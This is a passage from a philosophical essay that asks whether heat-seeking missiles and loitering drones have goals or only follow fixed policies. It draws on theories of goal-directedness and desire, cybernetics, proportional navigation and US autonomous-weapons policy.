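# Whether guided missiles and drones have goals or only carry out a fixed strategy

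## What it would mean for a missile to have a goal

A guided weapon is one that can be steered after launch, whether by a person, stored instructions or its own sensors. A heat-seeking missile uses a sensor to detect infrared radiation from the hot parts of an aircraft, and it keeps turning towards that radiation until it hits something or its flight ends. Some drones close on a target in a similar way. Such machines have interested philosophers since the 1940s because they made it natural to speak of goals outside biology.

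Suppose a pilot breaks hard to the left and the missile behind him turns left too. A witness might say "it is trying to hit the plane". An engineer might say "it turns whenever its sensor reports an angle". The witness and the engineer agree about every turn the missile makes, though people tend to hear the engineer as correcting the witness by showing that the missile only looked purposeful. Whether the two disagree about anything else depends on what the witness meant, since "trying to" or "having a goal" can mean several things.

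Philosophers disagree about what it means to have a goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, compares a heat-seeking missile to a falcon hunting its prey. Both pursue something and get past obstacles, which is roughly what having a goal means to the theorists he surveys. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, argues that a creature can act on a desire without having a goal, because having a goal requires accepting the desire and identifying with it. He concludes that animals that cannot reflect on their own impulses cannot regard anything as a goal. A missile easily meets the first standard, but even a mouse fails Frankfurt's, so two people arguing about whether missiles have goals could be asking different questions without noticing.

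### Four claims in one word

The witness's remark could amount to any of these:

- The missile's behaviour is goal-directed.
- The missile serves somebody's purpose.
- The missile itself has a desire to hit the aircraft.
- The missile cares whether it hits.

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends towards one result across varied circumstances. The definition is silent, on purpose, about what goes on inside the thing that behaves. This needs stressing because, as Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out, scientists use the phrase in two senses. Philosophers of biology have mostly meant that a process reliably reaches some endpoint in spite of disturbances. Students of animal minds usually mean that the behaviour comes from something like a belief and a desire. An insect flying towards a light is goal-directed in the philosophers' sense, while the students of animal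 minds would cite it as a case of mere instinct. Only the thinner sense is in play from here on. (It may be too thin to pick out a real kind of thing. Okasha raises the possibility that all these processes have in common is the impression they make on human observers.)

A thing can behave in this way without serving anyone's purpose. The human body shivers in the cold and sweats in the heat, which keeps its temperature near 37 degrees. Nobody designed it to do this, and it does so without the person intending it, even during sleep. Okasha gives other examples from the biologist Ernst Mayr, including a bacterium that moves towards oxygen and a salmon that returns to the stream where it hatched.

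A missile serves the purpose of the air force that fires it. This can be called a borrowed purpose, since the missile has it only because a designer or user does. A toilet cistern also serves its household's purpose, and its behaviour is goal-directed because it refills to the same level however much water has left it. Yet hardly anyone would say that the cistern wants to be full. To have a desire, the cistern would need a state of its own that has an outcome as its object and helps explain what the cistern does. Philosophers still disagree about what else a desire requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes rival theories that base desire on dispositions to act, pleasure, judgments about what is good, attention or learning.

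A person can want something without caring about it. Frankfurt's example is a person who, in an idle moment, feels like flicking away a crumb. He wants to do it and is content to act on the desire, but he wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. Quinn, reviewing Frankfurt's *The Reasons of Love*, reports a similar case, in which Frankfurt wants an ice cream cone for the pleasure of eating it but attaches no importance to getting one. The crumb is the clearer example, because missing a pleasure seems like a small loss.

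To care about an outcome is to stand to gain or lose by it. This follows Frankfurt's *The importance of what we care about* (1982), which holds that someone who cares about a thing can be harmed when it suffers and can benefit when it does well. In his later lectures, Frankfurt adds the stricter condition that someone who cares about a thing also wants to go on wanting it. This requires attitudes towards one's own desires, which he says other animals cannot have. It would be odd to hold missiles to a standard that dogs cannot meet, and the looser definition allows that a hungry dog cares about its dinner.

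The four claims are therefore separate, and they do not form a sequence in which each implies the one before. An umbrella serves a purpose but has no goal-directed behaviour. Okasha similarly notes that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. A weapon's behaviour can even tend towards a result other than its designer's purpose. Tugby recalls a case from Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two early theorists of self-correcting machines, in which a designer unintentionally builds a weapon so organised that it kills innocent people.

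### What a fixed strategy is

The engineer's description of the missile has a precise form. A conditional policy is a fixed rule that assigns an action to each possible input. Here is one with three lines, for a much simplified missile:

- If the hot spot is to the left, turn left.
- If the hot spot is to the right, turn right.
- If the hot spot is straight ahead or out of view, hold course.

If each turn swings the nose by two degrees and the hot spot starts six degrees to the left, the missile turns left three times and then flies straight. When the aircraft swerves and the hot spot appears four degrees to the right, two right turns bring it back to the centre. (Real missiles steer by a better rule, because this one tends to leave the missile trailing behind a crossing target.) Each line of the policy refers only to where a hot spot lies and which way to turn, not to an aircraft or a hit.

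A policy like this is a constrained strategy, because its designers fix the inputs, actions and admissible targets before launch. This missile detects only which side a hot spot is on, so it cannot detect anything else, such as the markings on the aircraft. It has three possible actions. Anything hot enough to trigger the sensor, and nothing else, qualifies as a target. In flight, the missile cannot add a fourth line to the policy or switch from the aircraft to a bridge.

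The fact that a machine only carries out a policy does not show that it has no goal, because policies can produce very different behaviour. With three inputs and three actions, there are twenty-seven possible policies (three choices of action for each input), and only three of them turn the missile towards the hot spot on whichever side it appears. If "left" and "right" were swapped in the first two lines, the missile would still follow a policy, just as fixed and constrained as before, but it would turn away from every aircraft it detected. Whether the missile's behaviour tends towards a hit therefore depends on which policy it follows. It also depends on the body that carries out the policy, since the original three lines would steer the missile away from the hot spot if the wires to its fins were crossed.

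The lecture slides *Intelligent Agents*, which accompany a standard artificial intelligence textbook, list both humans and thermostats as agents, and describe any agent's behaviour as a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. This function can be written as a table. The slides use a toy vacuum cleaner that works on two squares, each either clean or dirty, and can perceive only four situations. Even so, a table covering every history of up to ten perceptions would have about 1.4 million lines. A table for a human being would be too long to write out, but it exists in principle, with probabilities in place of single actions if people are partly random. Suppose that Nora wants tea, and that on one line of her table she sees an empty kettle and fills it. That line describes her behaviour accurately, but it doesn't show that she didn't want tea.

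If acting by a rule that maps inputs to actions meant having no goals, nobody would have goals. Showing that a missile only follows a fixed strategy is therefore not enough to show that it lacks them.

### What else would have to be true

A better, related argument depends on how simple the rule is. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett considers a thermostat that can be described as doing what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees, or as having a switch that closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. The second description covers everything the first does without mentioning a goal. Bennett argues that in such cases the goal description is false and we should drop it. Talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only where it unites a range of behaviour that no single mechanical generalization covers. The three-line missile clearly fails this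 test, while an animal passes it if it runs, digs, climbs or swims to get food, sometimes in response to a smell and sometimes to a sound.

On Bennett's view, the missile's rule counts against its having a goal because the rule is short, not because it is a policy. This therefore does not bring back the argument from policies. Nora's table is a policy too, but its billions of separate lines are not a generalization, and "she wants tea" picks out a pattern in them that one would otherwise miss.

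Christopher Peacocke objected that Bennett's condition would deny intentions to an animal merely because it had only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that he was happy to accept this result for a creature with one movement and one kind of trigger, though intuitions may well differ. The condition also comes in degrees, so a drone that combined several sensors with many kinds of manoeuvre might meet it better than a missile does. Bennett's argument is about behaviour guided by thoughts, so it bears on desire. He gives no reason to deny that the missile's path converges on the aircraft from many starting points, which is all that goal-directed behaviour requires.

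*Machine wanting* (2013) makes a more sweeping denial. It argues that wants and cares are physical things or events, so no chain of pure logic can end in one, and a machine of pure logic will never want anything or be goal-directed. That seems right about a rule considered as a piece of logic, since three lines on paper don't want anything. But Nora wants tea even though the table describing her doesn't. A missile is likewise a physical object, with a sensor and fins, and the three lines describe it. To settle whether anything in that object amounts to a desire, we have to look at how it works.

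### Why the answer matters

The answer affects what one should expect the missile to do. If the pilot dives behind a ridge, a missile that wanted the aircraft in roughly the way a hunter wants a deer might go around the ridge. Under the three-line policy, the missile will hold its course because the hot spot has gone out of view. The witness and the engineer agreed about every ordinary turn, but they disagree about this unusual case, where a good prediction is most useful.

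However, going round the ridge would not prove the witness right. Okasha describes Portia spiders, which hunt by making detours around obstacles and lose sight of their prey on the way. Experiments showed that the spider chooses its direction from moment to moment by a simple rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. It would therefore be wrong to explain the detour by a plan, even though the spider appears to survey the ground and plan a route before it sets off.

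Whether a missile has a desire of its own also affects whose act a strike is. If its purpose is only borrowed, the strike belongs to the people who designed, ordered and launched it, and the missile is just an instrument, like a bullet. If it had a desire of its own, the strike might also be the missile's act. That alone would not make the missile to blame, since Frankfurt allows that small children act on their impulses but does not count them as responsible persons, because they take no view of those impulses.

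Whether anyone could wrong a missile depends mainly on whether the missile cares about anything. People jam missiles, lure them off course and scrap them when they are old. If a missile has nothing at stake in hitting its target or staying intact, these acts may cost its owner money or save a pilot's life, but they are no loss to the missile.

The inquiry starts with how guided weapons steer. It then covers whether behaviour alone is enough to say that a weapon has a goal, what exactly that goal would be directed at, and what we gain by treating a machine as if it had beliefs and desires. The next topics are a test of whether a weapon's behaviour depends on its outcome, the conditions for desiring and caring, and the difference between a borrowed purpose and a purpose of one's own. Harm and responsibility come last because they depend on the answers to the earlier questions.

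## How guided weapons steer

A guided weapon corrects its path after launch, but the corrections need not rely on information from the target. The V-2, a rocket that Germany fired at London and other cities from 1944, received no signal from its target. Its crew specified the target before launch by lining the rocket up in the right direction and setting the speed at which its engine would stop. While the engine burned, gyroscopes sensed any tilt away from the planned orientation, and a small electronic computer moved rudders and exhaust vanes to correct it. On most V-2s, another instrument calculated the speed from the acceleration. At the set speed, the engine cut out and the rocket coasted without further steering, to a distance of up to 320 kilometres.

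The V-2 held its orientation by negative feedback, which means measuring an error and using that measurement to reduce it. The error was in the rocket's own orientation and did not depend on where London was. If London had moved ten kilometres east during the flight, the rocket would still have come down where London used to be.

A drone with a remote pilot can follow a moving target because the pilot watches the target on a screen, through the drone's camera. When a truck slides towards the left edge of the picture, she pushes a stick and the drone turns left. The drone's electronics keep it steady and carry out her commands, but the pilot makes the corrections towards the truck. Soldiers steered some early anti-tank missiles in much the same way, using a joystick while watching both the missile and the tank. Israeli troops facing such missiles found that it helped to shoot back as soon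 as they saw the smoke of a launch, since a gunner who lost concentration even briefly would probably miss.

A heat-seeking missile steers by homing, which means it uses signals it receives from the target. Nobody has to watch the target after launch.

The last of the four weapons is a loitering drone. Its operators send it to an area, where it circles until its software classifies something as a target, and then it attacks. The operators may never have seen the vehicle or radar it destroys.

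| Weapon | Where people specify the target | What the weapon senses | What needs correcting | What can change after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 | In the launch direction and the engine's cut-off speed | Its own orientation and acceleration | Departures from the planned orientation | Nothing about the target |
| Remotely piloted drone | On the pilot's screen, during the flight | Its own orientation, plus a camera picture for the pilot | Its balance (by the drone) and its course (by the pilot) | The target and the whole mission, while the radio link lasts |
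| Heat-seeking missile | In the pilot's choice of an aircraft, and in what the sensor responds to | The direction of a source of heat | Any turning of the line from the missile to that source | The course, as the source moves |
| Loitering drone | In a class of objects that its software recognises, and an area to search | Images, radar signals or other signs of that class | Its course over the area, then its course towards one object | Which object it attacks and, in some models, whether an operator calls it off |

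### How a missile homes

A homing missile senses its target with a seeker. In a heat-seeking missile, this is an infrared sensor on a swivelling mount that keeps it pointed at the source of heat. Engineers call the straight line from the missile to the target the line of sight. Because the seeker stays pointed along this line, its position gives the target's direction, and its swivelling gives the rate at which that direction changes. The fins then turn the missile the same way, in proportion to that rate. If the target swerves left, the line of sight starts turning left, and the missile turns left until the line stops turning. The seeker keeps measuring throughout, so each correction starts from wherever the last one left the missile.

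A weapon that steers by how fast the direction to its target is changing, rather than by the direction itself, uses the same quantity that sailors use to avoid collisions. Their rule is that if another ship stays on a constant bearing (the direction in which it lies) while getting closer, the two ships will collide unless one changes course or speed.

Suppose a ferry is four nautical miles south of a point and heading north at 8 knots, while a trawler is three nautical miles west of the same point and heading east at 6 knots. Both will reach the point in half an hour. From the ferry, the trawler lies about 37 degrees to the left of the bow. Fifteen minutes later, both ships have covered half their distance, and the gap between them has shrunk from five miles to two and a half. The trawler still lies 37 degrees to the left, because the sides of the triangle formed by the two ships and the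 point have all halved, leaving its angles unchanged. If the trawler had been travelling at only 4 knots, it would now lie 45 degrees to the left, and the ferry would pass safely in front of it.

A sailor who notices a constant bearing turns away. The missile does the opposite, turning whenever the bearing changes until it stops changing. Engineers call this rule proportional navigation, and most missiles that home on aircraft use some form of it:

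sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × turning rate of the line of sight

The closing speed is the rate at which the gap between missile and target shrinks, and N is a fixed number that the designers choose. Take N = 4, a closing speed of 600 metres per second and a line of sight that turns at 0.01 radians per second, which is a little over half a degree. The rule gives 4 × 600 × 0.01 = 24 metres per second squared, or about 2.4 times the acceleration due to gravity. When the line of sight isn't turning, the rule gives zero and the missile flies straight. (A simple heat sensor measures direction but not distance, so the designers have to put in an approximate value for the closing speed.)

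The three-line policy left the missile trailing behind a crossing aircraft. Under proportional navigation, the missile heads for a point in front of the aircraft, much as a hunter aims ahead of a flying duck. The hunter may do this by judging where the duck is about to be. The missile steers to stop its line of sight to the aircraft from turning, which is enough to put it on a collision course. No part of it works out a meeting point, although its steering would look like foresight to an onlooker.

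Proportional navigation is still a conditional policy. It assigns a turn to each combination of closing speed and turning rate. Its inputs and actions vary continuously, whereas the simplified missile had three of each. Engineers can also derive the rule by solving an optimization problem, but the missile doesn't solve that problem in flight.

### What a simple homing missile contains

A simple homing missile consists of a seeker, a circuit that converts the turning rate into a command for the fins, the fins themselves, a motor, and a warhead with a fuse. Several things that one might expect in a creature pursuing a goal are missing:

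- **A forecast of the explosion.** The fuse sets off the warhead when the missile touches the aircraft or passes close to it. Nothing in the steering circuit stands for the explosion, the damage or the loss of the aircraft.
- **A comparison of alternatives.** The formula yields one acceleration for each input. The missile does not work out what would follow from turning left and what would follow from turning right, and then take the better option.
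- **A record of success.** A missile that flies past its target stores nothing to mark the flight as a failure, and a missile that hits is destroyed.
- **Any means of revising the rule.** The formula and the value of N are the same at the end of the flight as at the beginning, however badly the flight has gone.

The weapon lacks all four, but its engineers had them. They knew what the warhead would do, compared different steering rules, kept the results of test firings and changed the design when the weapon missed too often.

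The list would be longer for more elaborate missiles. A missile with a digital computer, for example, may keep an estimate of the aircraft's position and speed and use it to ignore the flares that pilots drop as decoys. This amounts to a forecast of where the aircraft will be in the next moment. The forecast doesn't include the explosion, and the missile can't use it to judge whether its steering rule is a good one.

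### What drones do by themselves

An enemy can jam the radio link that a remotely piloted drone depends on, so some newer drones carry software that can take over part of the flight. In terminal guidance, for example, a person selects the target and the drone homes in on it over the last stretch of the flight.

Some drones are remotely piloted for most of the flight and behave like homing missiles at the end. Just Security's July 2026 commentary *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes reported examples. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 flew mostly under an operator's control until the final dive, but could keep pursuing a selected target if the link failed. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could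 adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal and carried software that could identify and rank targets from camera images.

Other drones can also search for targets. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects radar transmitters and attacks them. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming makes radio control impossible. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that once an Altius has found a possible target, the operator decides whether it attacks.

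These accounts warrant some caution because they come largely from intelligence services at war and companies that sell drones. They can also conflict. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes.

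Even if the boldest reports are accurate, a loitering drone can work by a conditional policy. It flies its search pattern until something in view fits its target class, then turns towards that object and homes in on it. The difficult part is deciding what fits. A radar transmitter can be identified by its signal, but a tank has to be picked out from a camera image, often by software that engineers have trained on examples. The drone is still following a policy, though one far harder to write down than proportional navigation.

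### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes weapons whose operators can stop an attack, as long as the weapon can proceed without them. A semi-autonomous weapon, when used as intended, engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

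The directive classes "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous if the people who use them rely on procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets an operator selected. If a pilot fires one heat-seeking missile at an aircraft he has picked out, and an identical one into a patch of sky to hit any hot object it finds, the first is semi-autonomous and the second is arguably autonomous, although both have the same parts and follow the same rule. Just Security makes a similar point about the Altius, which might well count as autonomous if its operators didn't keep the final decision.

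Whether a weapon is officially autonomous therefore depends partly on how people use it, and calling it autonomous does not imply that it has desires. The official definition also does not mention artificial intelligence, and the Harpy arguably met the definition in the early 1990s.

The directive also requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate without manual control. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports, and that they are not yet in widespread development.

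These rules may have changed since. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) described the 2023 text as the directive then in force. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version.

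The department is also planning for greater autonomy. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported in June 2026 that a revised targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor it. A Pentagon official told the agency that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously.

### Choosing a target and choosing a class

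In the official definition, the Department of Defense uses "select" to mean identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. This is more modest than the mental choice the word can suggest. Similarly, a vending machine identifies coins and accepts only the kinds its owner decided it should accept.

People also decided in advance that the Harpy would attack radars, and the drone cannot change that in flight. If two radars are transmitting in its search area, its software and position may determine which one it attacks, without a human choosing between them. The reports about the V2U and the other drones also describe machines that pick out an object, but none describes a machine that decides for itself what kinds of object to attack. A weapon can be fully autonomous under the directive even if people chose every class of target in advance.

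The directive distinguishes a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, from a class, such as a model of tank. Just Security describes a case where this distinction is hard to apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. Software that recognises tanks by their appearance could find a tank nearby, but it could not determine whether that tank had belonged to the formation, because this depends on where the tank was twenty minutes ago.

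## Defining purpose by behaviour: feedback, persistence and plasticity

A heat-seeking missile contains no forecast of the explosion and keeps no record of success, but it might still have a goal if having a goal depends only on how a thing behaves. The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow gave this idea its classic statement in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, Wiener and Bigelow had worked on systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War.

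Their method covers only what an object does to its surroundings and which outside events change what it does. It leaves out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. A cat and a torpedo have almost nothing in common inside, so any similarity between them has to be in how they move.

### The tree of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues count any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings as behaviour. They then sort behaviour by a series of questions, each of which applies only to what passed the one before:

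- Does the energy come from the object itself? If so, the behaviour is active. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which rides on moving air.
- Can we interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? If so, it is purposeful. A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event.
- Do signals from the goal alter the behaviour while it is going on? If so, it has feedback, and the authors call it teleological. A frog's strike at a fly has none, because the strike is over before anything the frog sees could change it.
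- Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards the place that the mouse is about to reach.

Predictions also differ in order. A cat chasing a mouse has to anticipate only the mouse's path, but someone who throws a stone at a running animal has to anticipate the stone's path as well as the animal's.

Of the four questions, only the second separates purposeful from purposeless behaviour, and it is the least precise. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls its own definition of purposeful behaviour "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept because people know purpose from their own voluntary acts. Someone who decides to drink chooses a result, the glass at her lips, but not which muscles to contract or in what order.

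They also deny that all machines are purposeful. Designers make a roulette wheel to favour no result. A clock has a designer with a purpose and moves in an orderly way, but it moves towards no particular final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but nothing in how it works tends towards a hit, since the same gun can fire at random. By contrast, they call machines such as target-seeking torpedoes "intrinsically purposeful". The officers who fire the gun and the torpedo may have the same purpose, but only the torpedo can change course after firing if the target ship turns away.

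The heat-seeking missile belongs with the torpedo because it carries its own fuel, its flight looks directed at an aircraft, and signals from the aircraft alter its course throughout. It should also count as predictive, because proportional navigation steers it towards a point ahead of the aircraft, much as the cat heads off the mouse. The missile's internal mechanism is irrelevant because the classification depends only on behaviour. The simpler missile with the three-line policy flies towards the hot spot's current position, so it belongs with the amoeba.

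The V-2 is harder to classify. It had feedback about its own orientation but none from London. In relation to London, it resembles a machine that the paper classes as purposeful without feedback, which is set to hit a luminous object although it cannot sense light. But the V-2 also resembles the gun, since its crew could have launched it in a random direction, and the paper never explains why the light-hitting machine is purposeful when the gun is not. The paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, in which case nothing could be purposeful without feedback. Perhaps the authors meant that a signal from the goal must arrive at some point, even if only beforehand, as when the frog sees the fly before it strikes. The V-2 would not meet even that condition, since only its crew knew where London was.

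A remotely piloted drone's place on the tree depends on whether the pilot is counted as part of the object. Together, the pilot and drone have feedback from the truck they are following, while the drone alone has feedback only for its balance. A loitering drone moves to the missile's place on the tree during its flight, once it detects a target and turns towards it.

The energy test seems out of place here. A glide bomb with a seeker corrects its course towards a target just as a missile does. But it has no motor and steers by using its fall and the air around it, so by the energy test it looks passive, like the soaring bird, and therefore could not be purposeful.

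### When feedback makes things worse

Negative feedback doesn't guarantee success. Suppose that a missile corrects its heading in steps, and that each time it turns against the error by k times the size of the error. Then:

new error = (1 − k) × old error

With k = 0.5, an error of 8 degrees becomes 4, then 2, then 1. With k = 2.5, an error of 8 degrees to the right becomes 12 to the left, then 18 to the right, then 27 to the left. Every turn is in the correct direction but overshoots by more than the error it was correcting. The error shrinks only if k lies between 0 and 2.

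Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this kind of failure in a machine that chases a moving light. Without enough damping to keep its corrections from overshooting, the machine swings more and more widely and misses. They compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand sways more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. From this comparison, they suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

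"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) also avoids an old difficulty about purposes, which is that a later event can seem to cause an earlier one. On its account, when a missile turns left to hit an aircraft, the present error causes the turn, not the later hit. The paper adds that teleology, in its sense, is not opposed to determinism. A missile can be purposeful even if a fixed rule settles every turn it makes.

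### Richard Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a perfectly still object would exhibit "behavior" if the things around it moved. He also noted that the definitions leave "correlation" undefined, and that the word ordinarily covers any two things that stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a firework that burns its own fuel and lands on a greenhouse has reached a final condition in which it is correlated with the greenhouse.

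His main objection was that nobody can pick out the goal of an inanimate sequence of events without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A missile's flight may end with a hit, but it also ends with a loud noise, a cloud of smoke and wreckage in a field. People call the hit the goal because they know what missiles are for.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. One of their examples, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls drives it. In both cases, the car swerves left if the man dodges left.

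The other example, a weapon that its designer unintentionally organises to kill innocent people, answers part of the charge. Suppose engineers want a missile to home on enemy radars, but a mistake in its electronics makes it home on ambulance radios. Someone who had never met the engineers could discover this by watching a few flights, and would then predict the next flight better than the engineers could. The missile's tendency is therefore distinct from what the engineers want. But the observer still has to treat the collision, rather than the noise or the smoke, as the result that counts, and the example doesn't explain how to do that without a human interest in collisions.

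Taylor replied that purposeful behaviour involves a belief and a desire. On this view, the driver pursues the man purposefully because he wants to run him down and believes steering towards him will do it. The mechanical controls move the car along the same path without wanting or believing anything. Taylor didn't require the belief to be conscious. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even though he had never thought about the chair. Taylor understood desire just as broadly. He also observed that people can know their own purposes without watching their behaviour.

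That observation counts against any purely behavioural account of human purpose. A woman who has just decided to go to Paris knows her purpose before she has packed a bag. It is less clear that it counts against the claim about missiles, because the two sides were partly talking about different things. Rosenblueth and Wiener had described a pattern that the car shows with or without a driver. Taylor had described a cause of that pattern which, he thought, only the driver could supply. (Hans Jonas later attacked the 1943 paper on related grounds, arguing that it confuses serving a purpose with having one.)

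### Plasticity and persistence

Given Taylor's charge, anyone who wanted to describe the pattern without mentioning purposes had to show how to do it. The best-known attempts are by Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, whom *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) lists among the philosophers who tried to replace terms like "purpose" with others. Nagel did not follow Taylor because he thought, as Okasha reports, that an account based on intentions could not cover machines, parts of organisms, or organisms that have no intentions. For example, a tadpole develops into a frog although nothing in its genes is much like a desire or a belief.

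The three accounts differ in detail, but Tugby extracts two conditions from the tradition, which together are supposed to be necessary and sufficient for goal-directedness:

- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if, when disturbances within a certain range occur, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a causal path to the outcome.

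A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system made no such changes. Neither condition mentions a goal or life. The *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* explains that this mattered to Nagel because he wanted to show that explanations of goal-directed processes in biology have the same structure as explanations in the physical sciences.

Sommerhoff's version centres on "directive correlation", which means, roughly, that an earlier event affects both the surroundings and the system's response so that the two match and the outcome follows. When a pilot starts to swerve, this affects where the aircraft will be and, through the seeker, where the missile will be. The missile turns the same way as the aircraft, which leads to a hit, whereas turning the opposite way would not. An unguided rocket flies the same path whatever the pilot does, so it matches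 the aircraft's movement only by luck.

The missile is clearly plastic with respect to hitting an aircraft, because it can start from behind, from one side, from above or from below and take a different path to the aircraft each time. It is also persistent, because it moves its fins to correct for a swerve that would otherwise make it miss.

How persistent it is depends on the "certain range" in the definition. Suppose that the fins can push the missile sideways at no more than 240 metres per second squared, which is about 24 times the acceleration due to gravity. In the t seconds before it reaches the aircraft, it can then shift its path by at most:

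½ × 240 × t² metres

If a swerve leaves the missile on a course that will pass 30 metres from the aircraft, it needs at least half a second to make up the difference. At a closing speed of 600 metres per second, the swerve has to happen while the missile is at least 300 metres away. With two seconds left, it could in principle make up 480 metres. With a tenth of a second left, it could make up little more than one. (A real missile would do somewhat worse, because its fins take time to move and its body takes time to respond.)

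The missile can also correct for a gust of wind or a slightly inaccurate launch, but not for thick cloud that blocks the infrared radiation, an aircraft that outruns it or a ridge between the two. A falcon can make up for more kinds of disturbance. If a hare runs into a thicket, the falcon can circle and wait, or look for another hare. Tugby quotes the biologist E. S. Russell, who included "the use of alternative means towards the same end" among the marks of goal-directed behaviour. A missile can take many paths to the aircraft but has only one means of reaching it, which is to turn towards a collision course.

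These conditions are in one way less strict than the 1943 paper's, because they don't require signals from the goal. The V-2 corrected for tilt, which made it persistent, over a narrow range, in reaching a certain patch of ground. It was hardly plastic, since a crew that moved the launch site had to aim the rocket again. A loitering drone meets the conditions much better than the V-2 or the heat-seeking missile, because it can reach a radar from anywhere in its search area, even if the radar only starts transmitting an hour after launch. Goal-directedness of this kind comes in degrees, and the missile falls between the V-2 and the drone.

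### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom, and if someone pushes it up the side, it rolls back. It reaches the same place from many starting positions and despite disturbances, so it seems to be plastic and persistent. The same is true of a pendulum that friction gradually brings to rest. If these count as goal-directed, the definition hasn't distinguished a missile from an ordinary object moving under gravity.

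The force that returns the marble gets stronger the further someone pushes it up the side, so it would be wrong to answer that the marble makes no compensating changes. The pull along the surface equals the marble's weight multiplied by the sine of the slope's angle, which is about 17 per cent of its weight at 10 degrees and about 34 per cent at 20 degrees.

Nagel therefore added a condition, taken from Sommerhoff and called orthogonality, that the variables controlling the result must be independent of each other. The general laws of physics must allow any value of one to occur with any value of the other. Okasha calls the requirement somewhat obscure, but it is easier to understand when applied to the missile.

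In the missile, the variables are the turning rate of the line of sight and the angle of the fins. They vary together only because a circuit links them, not because of a law of nature. If an engineer cuts the wires between the seeker and the fins, the fins can take any angle whatever the aircraft is doing. The designers could also have chosen a different link, such as one with a negative value of N, which turns the missile away. In the bowl, the variables are the marble's position and the pull towards the bottom. The slope at each point fixes the pull, so there is no separate link to cut.

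A critic can respond that someone chose the shape of the bowl too. If the bowl is turned upside down, the marble rolls away from the centre under the same laws, much as the missile turns away from the aircraft if the wires are crossed. The critic is right that both results depend on how someone arranged the parts, so physical law alone doesn't send the marble to the middle. But the missile's fins could be in any position at a given moment of the flight, and a separate process measures the error and moves them to the right one. Once the bowl is in place, the marble has no second part that could produce the wrong response.

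Independence therefore seems to distinguish the missile from the marble. It also seems to distinguish the thermostat from the marble, because the thermostat's heater could be on in a hot room if the switch failed. It may not give the right answer in every case. Okasha concludes that no version of the programme has managed to exclude cases like the marble, identify a single goal for each process and allow for goals that a process never reaches.

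### Missiles that miss

The last of these difficulties matters a great deal for weapons, because they often miss. Both conditions in the definition describe a system that achieves the outcome or stays on a path to it. A missile that runs out of speed a kilometre short of the aircraft does neither, yet it would be strange to conclude that its flight was never directed at the aircraft. Tugby cites Lowell Nissen's complaint that such accounts are "trial and success" theories, which cannot accommodate goals that a system fails to reach.

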